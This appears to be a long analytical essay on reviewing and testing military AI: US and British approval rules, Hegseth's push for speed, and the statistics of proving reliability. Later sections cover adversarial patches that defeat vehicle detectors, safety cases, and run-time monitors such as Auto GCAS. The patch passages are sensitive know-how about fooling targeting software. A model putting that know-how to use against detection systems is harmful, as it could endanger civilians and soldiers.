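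Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But officials have little reason to exaggerate the failings of their own work, so the four admissions deserve some weight. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which is not a department instruction, as the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out, and projects can proceed without following them. The survey therefore shows that such guidance can go unfollowed, but it does not show that anyone avoided the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09.

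The office that helps staff learn the tenets is also understaffed. The department authorised it to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled as of February, and the GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The department accepted the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage. KJZZ reported that the department had not acted by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the GAO published its findings.

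### The argument from competitive pressure

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, thinks reviews of this kind can do more harm than good. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that the pace of war is changing faster than the process that supports it. The story also attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the effects of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users want.

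Hegseth's argument starts from the true premise that delay can kill. If an army spends six months reviewing a device that stops enemy drones, soldiers whom an imperfect version would have saved may die in the meantime. A review is worth its delay only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. That balance will differ between applications, so Hegseth's general statement does not show that speed is worth the risk for every kind of AI.

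The case for speed is strong for defences against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's approval processes for these weapons as historically lengthy. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) summarises the changes Hegseth ordered in a memo signed on 28 September 2026. One service may no longer repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

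Ending duplicate reviews saves time with little loss of safety, since a second team that checks the same jammer for the same use will probably learn little. Other delays are necessary. If the vehicle drone has to work in snow, for example, its snow trials have to wait for winter, whatever the deadline. The memo also allows interim approvals, which let operators use a system before its longer-term documentation is complete if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. This seems reasonable for a sensor that only detects drones, but it would be much less reasonable for the vehicle drone if the missing document were the independent verification of its labels.

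Hegseth also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, and the rejection goes to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. This should expose officials who block useful equipment for no good reason. But it also makes refusing more trouble, so a reviewer with real doubts about a system might approve it to avoid a dispute. However, the memo leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, and it counts a delivery as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely.

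Competitive pressure is a less convincing reason to shorten reviews once both sides respond to it. If one country cuts its testing because a rival might, and the rival then does, both have less reliable weapons and neither gains an advantage. Speed also does not always come at the expense of care. An army has its own reasons to test whether a drone mislabels the army's lorries as enemy armour, because that mistake is a military failure as well as an ethical one. It has less military reason to find out how often the drone mislabels civilian cars. Formal safeguards matter most for such errors because they harm people outside the army.

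An institution under pressure could weaken the British rules without breaking them. The Army could make optimistic assumptions about its controls, tailor the requirements it cannot meet, and accept a trade-off between ethical risk and military need. JSP 936 permits each step under stated conditions, and each might be justified on its own. There is no public evidence that the ministry has misused this freedom. But its process can be relied on to either fix a project or stop it only if people use their discretion cautiously when their superiors want equipment quickly.

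American reviewers may soon have much more to examine. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robotic systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation the planners are seeking. Under the 2023 directive, any new autonomous weapons outside the exemptions would still need two reviews by the same few senior officials.

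### Changes to the rules

The department can also change the directive itself. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The president's memorandum gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline therefore fell in early September. KJZZ in October and Vincent in December do not mention a new directive, but neither was writing about the revision, so the department may have issued one.

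A revision could weaken the senior reviews without removing them, either by lengthening the list of exemptions or by changing the definition that determines which weapons need review. For example, if a new text treated a model of lorry as a specific group of targets, a drone that looks for any lorry of that model would become semi-autonomous and escape review without any change to the drone itself. The definitions are already in dispute. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for an update and says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

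NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which includes Bloomberg's reporting, reports that in April the department approved an unannounced revision to its guidance on how US forces choose targets. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A department official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter concerns what commanders may need later, so it doesn't contradict that statement about present practice, but it does show that the department is considering weapons for which the statement would no longer be true.

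Congress could limit the department's freedom to rewrite its rules by putting some of them into law. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress at committee level, which is well short of a statute. One Senate bill, S. 4697, published on GovInfo, defines the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI as the version in effect on 1 January 2025. Fixing the date would keep the legal meaning stable even if the department later replaced the strategy, but it would also make the law slower to adapt if the old version proved mistaken.

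British policy is under review too. The Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the November 2024 text was due for review by November 2026. At the December 2025 meeting of the ethics panel, officials discussed updating the department's wider approach to AI, and members wanted the new version to cover AI agents and the ethical risks of not using AI. The ministry recorded this as emerging thinking, with no decision on who or what should select targets. The Financial Times also reported only that officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. If ministers did lift it, the Army could ask for a version of the vehicle drone that attacks what it recognises. Under the 2024 text, the team would then have to re-examine how people control the drone and who answers for its use.

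## What testing can and cannot establish

British and American officials both rely on test results when they decide whether to approve a military AI system. To test the drone that recognises vehicles ahead of the guns, a verification team might fly 300 trials over vehicles it has already identified and count the wrong labels. A drone that mislabels a vehicle once in every 1,000 trials would pass this test without a mistake about three times out of four.

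### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the drone fails any one trial with probability p. It passes that trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p must make n large enough that a drone with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

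The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p. It takes about 300 failure-free trials to show a failure rate below one in 100, and about 30,000 to show one below one in 10,000. If the drone fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the second claim.

The 95% means that a drone exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in twenty. The chance that a drone which passes is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such drones usually are.

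*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Because real cars will sometimes kill people, their death rate would also have to be estimated, and doing so to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show an acceptable rate.

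The difficulty of proving reliability through testing predates machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement for aircraft controls, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to run one copy of such a system for more than a million years before seeing a failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults are the rarest and take longest to find. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli projected that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to find.

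Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, yet recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

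Few military systems need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The acceptable rate depends on how often soldiers use the system and the consequences of a failure. If artillery officers receive 10,000 vehicle labels a month, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means about one wrong label a month, and some of those errors will be harmless. The Ministry of Defence's assurance rules do not specify an acceptable rate. Until someone chooses one, a tester cannot say whether 300 trials are enough.

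### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the chance of failure stays the same, and the trials are run under the conditions in which soldiers will use the system. Testers must also be able to tell when the system has failed.

Testers can easily overestimate how many independent trials a set of video frames provides. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detection software on 3,316 frames from 80 videos of military and civilian vehicles. If a detector made no mistakes on these frames, counting each frame as a separate trial would support a failure rate below about one in 1,100. But neighbouring frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, so a detector that recognises it in one will probably recognise it in the next.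 Counting each video as one trial would support only a rate below about one in 27. Even 80 may overstate the number of independent trials, because all the videos came from two sites.

Testing under representative conditions is even harder. An engineer on a safety mailing list calculated that 100 driverless cars could show a satisfactory crash rate in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced. A car company can find out what those conditions are, since the roads will be much the same next year, but an army does not know where its next war will be, what the enemy's vehicles will look like, or how many civilians will be fleeing on the same roads.

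In war, failures also tend to cluster. Five hundred drones running the same software will probably all misidentify the same tarpaulin, whereas a gunner may correctly identify a shape that the gunner beside him misreads. An average of one failure in 10,000 could therefore mean no failures for months, followed by dozens in an afternoon.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a correctly measured failure rate can mislead a commander who does not know how common valid targets are. Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. It detects 95% of the valid targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. It therefore flags 95 valid targets and 198 other objects, so about two-thirds of the objects it flags are not valid targets.

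The software finds 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900 objects, or 2%. The officer receives 293 alarms, and only about a third of them are correct.

A manufacturer could truthfully describe this software as 98% accurate, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Software that never flagged anything would score 99%. The officer needs to know what share of alarms are right, which depends on how common targets are in the area as well as on the software. On a front where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are valid targets, the same software would produce 950 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so about five in six would be right. If the army moved the drone to a district with ten targets among 10,000 objects, only about one alarm in twenty would be right.

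Developers can raise the share of alarms that are correct by reducing false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would make about 83% of the alarms in the original example correct. But a stricter threshold usually makes the software miss more real targets, and commanders who fear an ambush may not accept that. The share of correct alarms is lowest when the real event almost never happens, as with a nuclear launch.

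Two false alarms in three may be tolerable in a system that only suggests where to look, but a weapon that fires on every alarm would make 198 attacks on the wrong objects. A ministry that approves software for suggesting where to look therefore has no evidence that it is fit to trigger a weapon, however precise the test results are.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ systematically from its training data, as when homing software trained on summer farmland is used over snow. The software still works as built, but its test results no longer describe how well it performs.

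Liezenga and colleagues, who work for European research institutes and arms companies, tested how well object-detection software works on military scenes after civilian training. They ran eight families of software, most of them trained on everyday photographs, on footage that no developer could have used for training. The footage showed tanks, artillery vehicles, cars and people at a French military site and in snow near a Norwegian testing facility, sometimes obscured by trees or rain. The best version scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that falls when software misses objects or raises false alarms. On a stricter form of the measure, none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

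These scores do not mean that the software missed seven vehicles in ten, because some detectors lost points for drawing a box around a tank that left out its gun barrel, an error that would hardly matter to a gunner. In one respect the test was easier than the drone's task, since the researchers put tanks and cars in a single "vehicle" class and the software did not have to tell them apart. They did not test a detector trained on military images, so the results cannot show how much such training would improve the scores. The results do show that a ministry buying a good civilian detector cannot assume that its published scores will hold.

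*SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software for finding surface landmines, tested the same detectors on familiar and unfamiliar data. Every detector was less accurate on the unfamiliar data. The most robust fell from 0.880 to 0.799 on the main measure and hardly at all on a stricter one. Many of the others scored well on familiar data but dropped considerably further. A team that chose a detector by its scores on familiar data alone could easily pick one that does worse in the field.

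Monitoring, which the ministry requires, can warn operators that conditions have changed, but the warning has to come in time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that comparisons of monitoring tools often measure only how accurately they detect a shift, not how long they take. If the vehicle drone needs twenty minutes of snowy pictures before it reports a problem, the guns may already have fired based on its labels.

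### An enemy who looks for failures

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (European Defence Agency, 2025) contrasts civil aviation, where rules keep operating conditions stable, with war, where an enemy hides, deceives and deliberately changes conditions to mislead the other side's systems.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make detection software fail. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes a 2025 experiment that tested one using a sheet of A4 paper and an ordinary phone, which filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. When the pedestrian held blank paper, the software detected a person with confidence above 0.9. When the patch was on the pedestrian's chest, the software did not detect a person. The car, phone and pedestrian were the same in both cases, so something else is unlikely to have caused the failure, but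 this was a small demonstration on civilian software.

Patches also work on vehicles seen from above. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports tests of printed patches on real cars in a side street and a car park, under different lighting. The attack worked much better in some scenes than in others, with results from 0.197 to 0.746 on a scale where lower values mean a stronger effect on the detector's confidence that an object was there. The patch design that did best in digital images was not the one that did best on the real cars, so a defender who tests patches only on a computer may prepare for the wrong one.

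An adversary of this kind undermines the trial formula. Suppose one pattern in a billion would make the drone label a tank as a civilian lorry. Random trials would almost certainly miss it, and the tester could honestly report a tiny failure rate. An enemy who found the pattern would paint it on every tank. He could also exploit the opposite mistake by using decoys to draw fire towards a village. The failure rate in war would then depend on what the enemy had discovered, which counting earlier successes cannot measure.

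To fool a drone, the enemy has to find a pattern that works against the army's particular software, even in bad light or under mud, and a drone that combines a camera with a heat sensor may be harder to fool. But enemies collect crashed drones, so an army cannot rely on keeping its software out of their hands.

### Systems that change after approval

Armies will want to update their software when an enemy finds a trick that works against it. After each update, testers have to work out how much of the earlier evidence still applies. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes a constant chance of failure, and they note that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing.

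In a laboratory experiment, Liezenga and colleagues retrained a detector on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities to improve its performance on aerial images. Its score on those images rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on images taken from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. Its combined score only changed from 27.1 to 26.7, so a team that checked only that figure would have concluded that the retraining had almost no effect.

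Retesting old abilities after each update, as JSP 936 requires, should catch a change of this size. Ruling out a rare new fault would take far more work. If the vehicle drone needs 30,000 clean trials and the army updates it every week, a strict tester would have to repeat all 30,000 every week. Retraining may adjust nearly every value in the model, so it is hard to show which old results still apply, though engineers can argue that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged.

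A system that learns continuously in the field creates the same problem, but with no set point at which to test it. Two drones that left the factory identical might behave differently after a month on different fronts. JSP 936 permits modification in service if there is a plan to control it. Where people and AI learn from each other, it requires assurance of each human-AI team's overall behaviour, case by case. That is sensible, but it would be very expensive with hundreds of teams. An army can avoid most of the expense if it collects data in the field, retrains the software centrally and sends out a fixed, tested version. However, the software would then adapt more slowly to new enemy tactics.

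### Swarms

Swarms multiply the number of situations to test. Suppose each drone can be in any of ten states, such as low battery or lost radio contact. Eight drones together would then have 100 million possible combinations, and testing one every second would take more than three years. Twenty drones would have too many combinations to test them all.

Most researchers test swarms in easier conditions than soldiers would face. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms and similar groups of robots. Only 8% included outdoor experiments, and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

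Their own experiments involved 140 outdoor flights, counting each vehicle's flight separately, and included six flights by a swarm of eight small drones. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing everywhere it could be during the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones braked. To test this, the team ordered all eight drones to fly to the same point, as a faulty controller might. They all stopped without colliding.

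The flights also revealed message delays that the simulator had missed because its drones had perfect radio links. The slowest message in the field took about 2.8 seconds, and a box that arrives that late covers only another 1.2 seconds of flight. In the first round of flights, two of the eight drones had much longer worst-case delays than the others, despite identical hardware and software, and the researchers did not establish why.

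If each of the six swarm flights counts as one trial, six flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 39% per flight. The researchers' confidence rests much more on the geometry of the boxes, which works for any pair of drones if the model of their motion is right and messages arrive. Their evidence also covers only collisions, not whether a swarm would choose the right targets or what it would do if an enemy jammed half of its radios.

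Reliability calculations for drone swarms can look more certain than they are. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) bases its reliability figures on the assumption that a safety monitor catches more than 99.91% of faults and fails independently of the computer it monitors. The paper acknowledges that a shared power supply could cause both to fail together. It also says that checking unpredictable replanning, in which a swarm reassigns its own tasks, is an open research problem.

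### How far other methods help

Testers have good replies to many objections about the limits of testing. They can search for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up at random, and they can examine the software's internal workings.

A computer can simulate 30,000 trials overnight, with weather and vehicles that the army could never assemble on a range, and no one gets hurt. But the simulator has to include whatever causes real failures. Field trials can check this for common failures. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 flights, this check could take about as many real flights as the simulation was supposed to save. Simulation helps most when engineers understand the cause of a failure, such as a radio delay, and can measure it separately and add it to the simulator.

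Synthetic data can also improve the software. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used generated aerial images to train vehicle detectors for regions outside the original data. Scores rose by 4 to 23% compared with training on the original data alone. That reduces the number of failures, but an army still needs real images from the new region to find out how many remain.

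Stress testing concentrates on the conditions where failure is most likely, which can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers have good reason to believe that a drone fails only in snow at dusk, and that it will meet those conditions in one flight in 100. To show an overall failure rate below one in 10,000, they need only show a rate below one in 100 in snow at dusk. That takes about 300 trials instead of 30,000. But this works only if the drone is reliable everywhere else and snow at dusk is as rare as expected. An enemy who learns of the weakness may make those conditions more common by choosing to attack in them.

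Red teams, groups of specialists who play the enemy and try to fool the system, find weaknesses that random trials would miss, which engineers can then work to fix. If a red team finds nothing, the army learns only that this team could not fool the system in the time available. A real enemy will have more time and stronger reasons to keep trying.

Staged fielding limits the harm while evidence builds up. The EDA white paper describes a sequence from simulation and controlled tests through field trials and live exercises to a final check before deployment. An army could continue the sequence in service, first letting the vehicle drone label vehicles without sending the labels to the guns, then using it on open ground, and only later near towns. After 300 uses without a failure, it could claim a failure rate below 1%, and after 3,000, a rate below 0.1%. Staging requires as many trials as before,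 but the early ones carry less risk. If the later ones are live attacks, civilians bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend that governments design rules for self-driving cars that can adapt as evidence comes in, because some uncertainty will remain.

The great advantage of evidence from use is that the conditions are real. But operators often cannot find out whether the system was right, for example when a wreck lies ten kilometres behind the front. Past use is also a poorer guide once the enemy has had time to adapt, and two years of good results against one army may be little help in predicting how the system will perform in the first week against another.

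Ministries can also compare a machine with the people it replaces, which JSP 936 allows. This comparison takes far fewer trials where people often make mistakes. Human drivers rarely cause deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet with a true death rate 20% lower would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show the difference. But if observers misidentify one vehicle in 20, about 60 trials without a failure would show that the drone does better, provided that both face the same vehicles under the same pressure. Armies would first have to measure how often their observers make mistakes, and a trial on a quiet range would not show how observers perform under fire.

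Narrower operating conditions bring the formula's assumptions closer to the truth, because testers can sample open farmland in daylight far better than they can sample "war". A drone restricted to those conditions still needs as many trials as any other to support a given failure rate, but fewer civilians may be present, which would make a higher failure rate acceptable. Simple designs have a similar benefit. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A swarm whose drones share only their positions would be easier to justify than one whose drones negotiate over targets. These benefits depend on the system staying within its limits, which is why the EDA expects more reliance on monitoring and correcting systems while they are running.

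Systems that people use rarely and can test quickly are another partial exception. By Butler and Finelli's figures, testers could test a system that handles one input a day even to the one-in-a-billion level in about sixteen months, if each input took a tenth of a second to check. Planning software might be fast enough to test this way, but somebody would still have to know the correct answer for every test case. For a question such as whether a plan puts too many civilians at risk, there may be no agreed answer.

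### Not yet, or not at all

A concept that needs a large number of trials is not necessarily unsafe in principle. The budget may be too small or the standard too strict. Predictive maintenance is easier to test than almost any weapon, because aircraft fly every day, mechanics can inspect the parts, and no enemy influences which parts wear out. Testing and routine use can therefore establish quite a lot about it. The vehicle drone's performance in snow has not yet been established, but winter trials can settle it. The same is probably true of a swarm's ability to avoid collisions, since engineers can combine flight tests with calculations about a few simple rules.

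Better test equipment would not solve the problem of enemy deception, because no one can sample before a war the tricks an enemy will invent after studying the weapon. Testers can report how the system performed against the tricks they tried, but no number of trials can support a trustworthy claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 against an opponent who is looking for the failures. The same limit applies to an alarm for a kind of attack that has never happened, and to a weapon that keeps changing itself after testing.

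A defender of such weapons can fairly object that no army has ever tested a soldier 30,000 times, if critics demand a proven failure rate from machines and nothing comparable from people. But armies have long experience of how soldiers fail, and one soldier's mistake is not repeated at the same moment by 500 others. The objection is strongest where the ministry would accept a modest failure rate, because a few hundred realistic trials against a determined red team could then provide considerable evidence that the weapon meets it.

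A gap in the test evidence does not always rule out a weapon concept. A ministry may be able to limit the harm without knowing the failure rate, for example by restricting a loitering drone's attacks to a barracks that civilians never enter. That safeguard is not available for a drone that hunts armed men in an inhabited city. Enemy fighters there can dress as civilians, and a patch or decoy that defeats the drone's target recognition once can do so repeatedly. Testing alone could not show that this drone was safe before its first use, so an army that wanted to field it would need other evidence.

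## Safety cases and limits built into the system

Engineers usually combine trial results with design analysis, operating rules and built-in limits in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse AI's safety risks and include them in the safety case for the wider system.

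### A safety case for a ship's gun

Suppose a navy wants to use its defensive gun in automatic mode. The main claim in its safety case might be that the gun will cause no intolerable unintended harm while the ship is on the open sea and the crew has set the gun to engage low-flying missiles. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims and state the evidence and assumptions behind each.

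| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires only at objects that fly fast, low and towards the ship | A review of the firing rule, live firings at target drones, replays of radar recordings | The radar measures speed, height and course correctly, even under jamming |
| Nothing but a missile flies that way near the ship | Records of civilian flights, flight plans of friendly aircraft | Traffic resembles the records, and friendly pilots keep to their plans |
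| Missed rounds do not hit other ships | The known range of the ammunition, tests of the stops that block certain firing directions | The crew knows where other ships are |
| The crew can stop the gun | Tests of the switch, timed drills | The crew notices a mistake in time |

The argument explains why these claims together are enough to support the main one. If the gun fires only at objects that behave like missiles, and only missiles behave that way, it will not fire at an airliner. Even when the gun correctly fires at a missile, rounds that miss could hit a fishing boat, so the engineers need separate evidence about where the rounds land. The crew's switch is there in case one of the other claims is false.

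The assumption most likely to fail is that only a missile will fly like a missile. The navy can test its radar and gun, but it does not control everyone who flies near the ship. A friendly pilot with a broken radio might come home low and fast, straight towards the gun, which would shoot him down while working as designed. If he were three kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second when the gun opened fire, the crew would have at most ten seconds to recognise him and stop the gun.

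The crew can at least check the assumption, because the engineers have written it down. The crew might leave automatic mode off whenever friendly aircraft are due. If the ship enters a busy strait, the assumption is no longer reasonable and the navy needs a new safety case.

The engineers also have to decide what the gun should do when something breaks. JSP 936 asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe", meaning it stops, or "fail operational", meaning it keeps working. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a maintenance program. Shutting down a gun when its radar gives strange readings prevents it from hitting a friendly aircraft but also leaves it unable to stop a missile.

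A safety case can give false confidence because its writers usually want the system approved, and because it leaves out any danger that nobody thought of. Reviewers from outside the project can look for missing dangers, though they may overlook the same ones.

An engineer can read the gun's firing rule. If the navy replaced it with a neural network, the engineers would have no rule to review and would lose part of their evidence for the first claim. They could instead leave the network unverified and add a simpler device that can override it.

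### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance uses a simple, verified monitor to override a complex controller that is about to leave a safe region. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common version, the Simplex architecture. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. An untrusted controller, which could be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
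2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the vehicle.
3. If the vehicle would stay in the safe region, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch hands control to a simple backup, such as full braking.
5. When the danger is over, the switch returns control to the original controller.

A vehicle is in the safe region only if the backup could still prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so it is outside the safe region.

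For a driverless lorry heading towards a wall, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest braking available. The lorry needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If x stands for the lorry's present distance and speed together, then the margin it has left is

h(x) = d − v²/(2b)

The lorry is in the safe region when h(x) ≥ 0. The monitor allows a command that would change x to x′ only if h(x′) ≥ 0.

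Suppose the lorry is travelling at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 42 metres from the wall, h is 2. If the controller commands an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second, the lorry would end up just under 40 metres from the wall and need just over 42 to stop. h would be about −2, so the monitor blocks the command. Coasting for a tenth of a second would bring h to exactly zero, which is allowed. Coasting again would take h below zero, so the backup brakes and the lorry stops right at the wall, though real designers would add a buffer.

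If the lorry starts in the safe region, it stays there whatever the controller commands, because the monitor blocks every command that would take it out and braking always keeps it inside. The proof does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network controller every week without verifying the monitor again. This removes much of the need to retest for the dangers the monitor covers. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

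The proof depends on an accurate model of the lorry. On ice that halves the braking, the lorry would need 80 metres to stop, but the monitor would still calculate 40. Engineers can protect against this by assuming the worst braking the lorry might have, but then the lorry will drive slowly on dry roads too.

Simplex can also switch back and forth rapidly near the boundary. Engineers call this chatter, and it can wear out parts. Other monitors avoid an abrupt switch by choosing the safe command closest to the controller's original command, but this takes more computing. Hobbs and colleagues think this approach eliminates chatter. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies chatter as a problem in a well-known type of these monitors too. It favours Simplex for machines with little computing power or time to spare.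 Many small military drones would fit that description.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

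Auto GCAS is a run-time assurance system in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and acts when that path is about to enter a buffer above the ground.

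Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company repeated those totals as minimums when it announced a sale to Israel, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US government and sells it, but the Air Force Safety Center has confirmed some of the rescues. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* quotes the center crediting the system with saving two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of them.

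The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The system must not act during a landing or while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, because a sudden climb then could cause the kind of accident it is supposed to prevent. It also must not act if a part it relies on has failed. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted.

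This restraint mattered because the pilot can turn Auto GCAS off. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that a single unnecessary climb would probably lead pilots to do so. Soldiers might likewise remove a weapon's limits if the limits stopped it from firing during an ambush. That may put civilians at risk, whereas turning off Auto GCAS mainly endangers the pilot.

A monitor also needs correct information. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that people should not simply blame the crash on Taiwan not yet having fitted Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

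### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have let machine-learning software fly a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In mock dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never did during the dogfights.

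The X-62A also has automatic "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits on the aircraft, according to The Air Current. These are independent of the learned software. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that a related programme could therefore update its AI agents after a flight and fly the new versions within hours. Run-time assurance lets engineers change learned software they do not fully understand without making the aircraft unsafe to test.

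The flights are weaker evidence about the AI itself. Even if all 21 flights count as successful trials, they rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight. Kohler does not say how often the safety trips activated, so the AI may have behaved well throughout or the trips may have corrected it. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials would not say how often the AI won, because the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely.

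A monitor is barely tested if the controller never goes near the limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis of a hypothetical flight test, therefore includes trials in which a scripted controller replaces the neural network. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a harder test on the real X-62A, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The monitor completed all 14 planned test points. These results are more informative about the monitor than an uneventful flight by a cautious network would be, but the tests did not include a learned controller.

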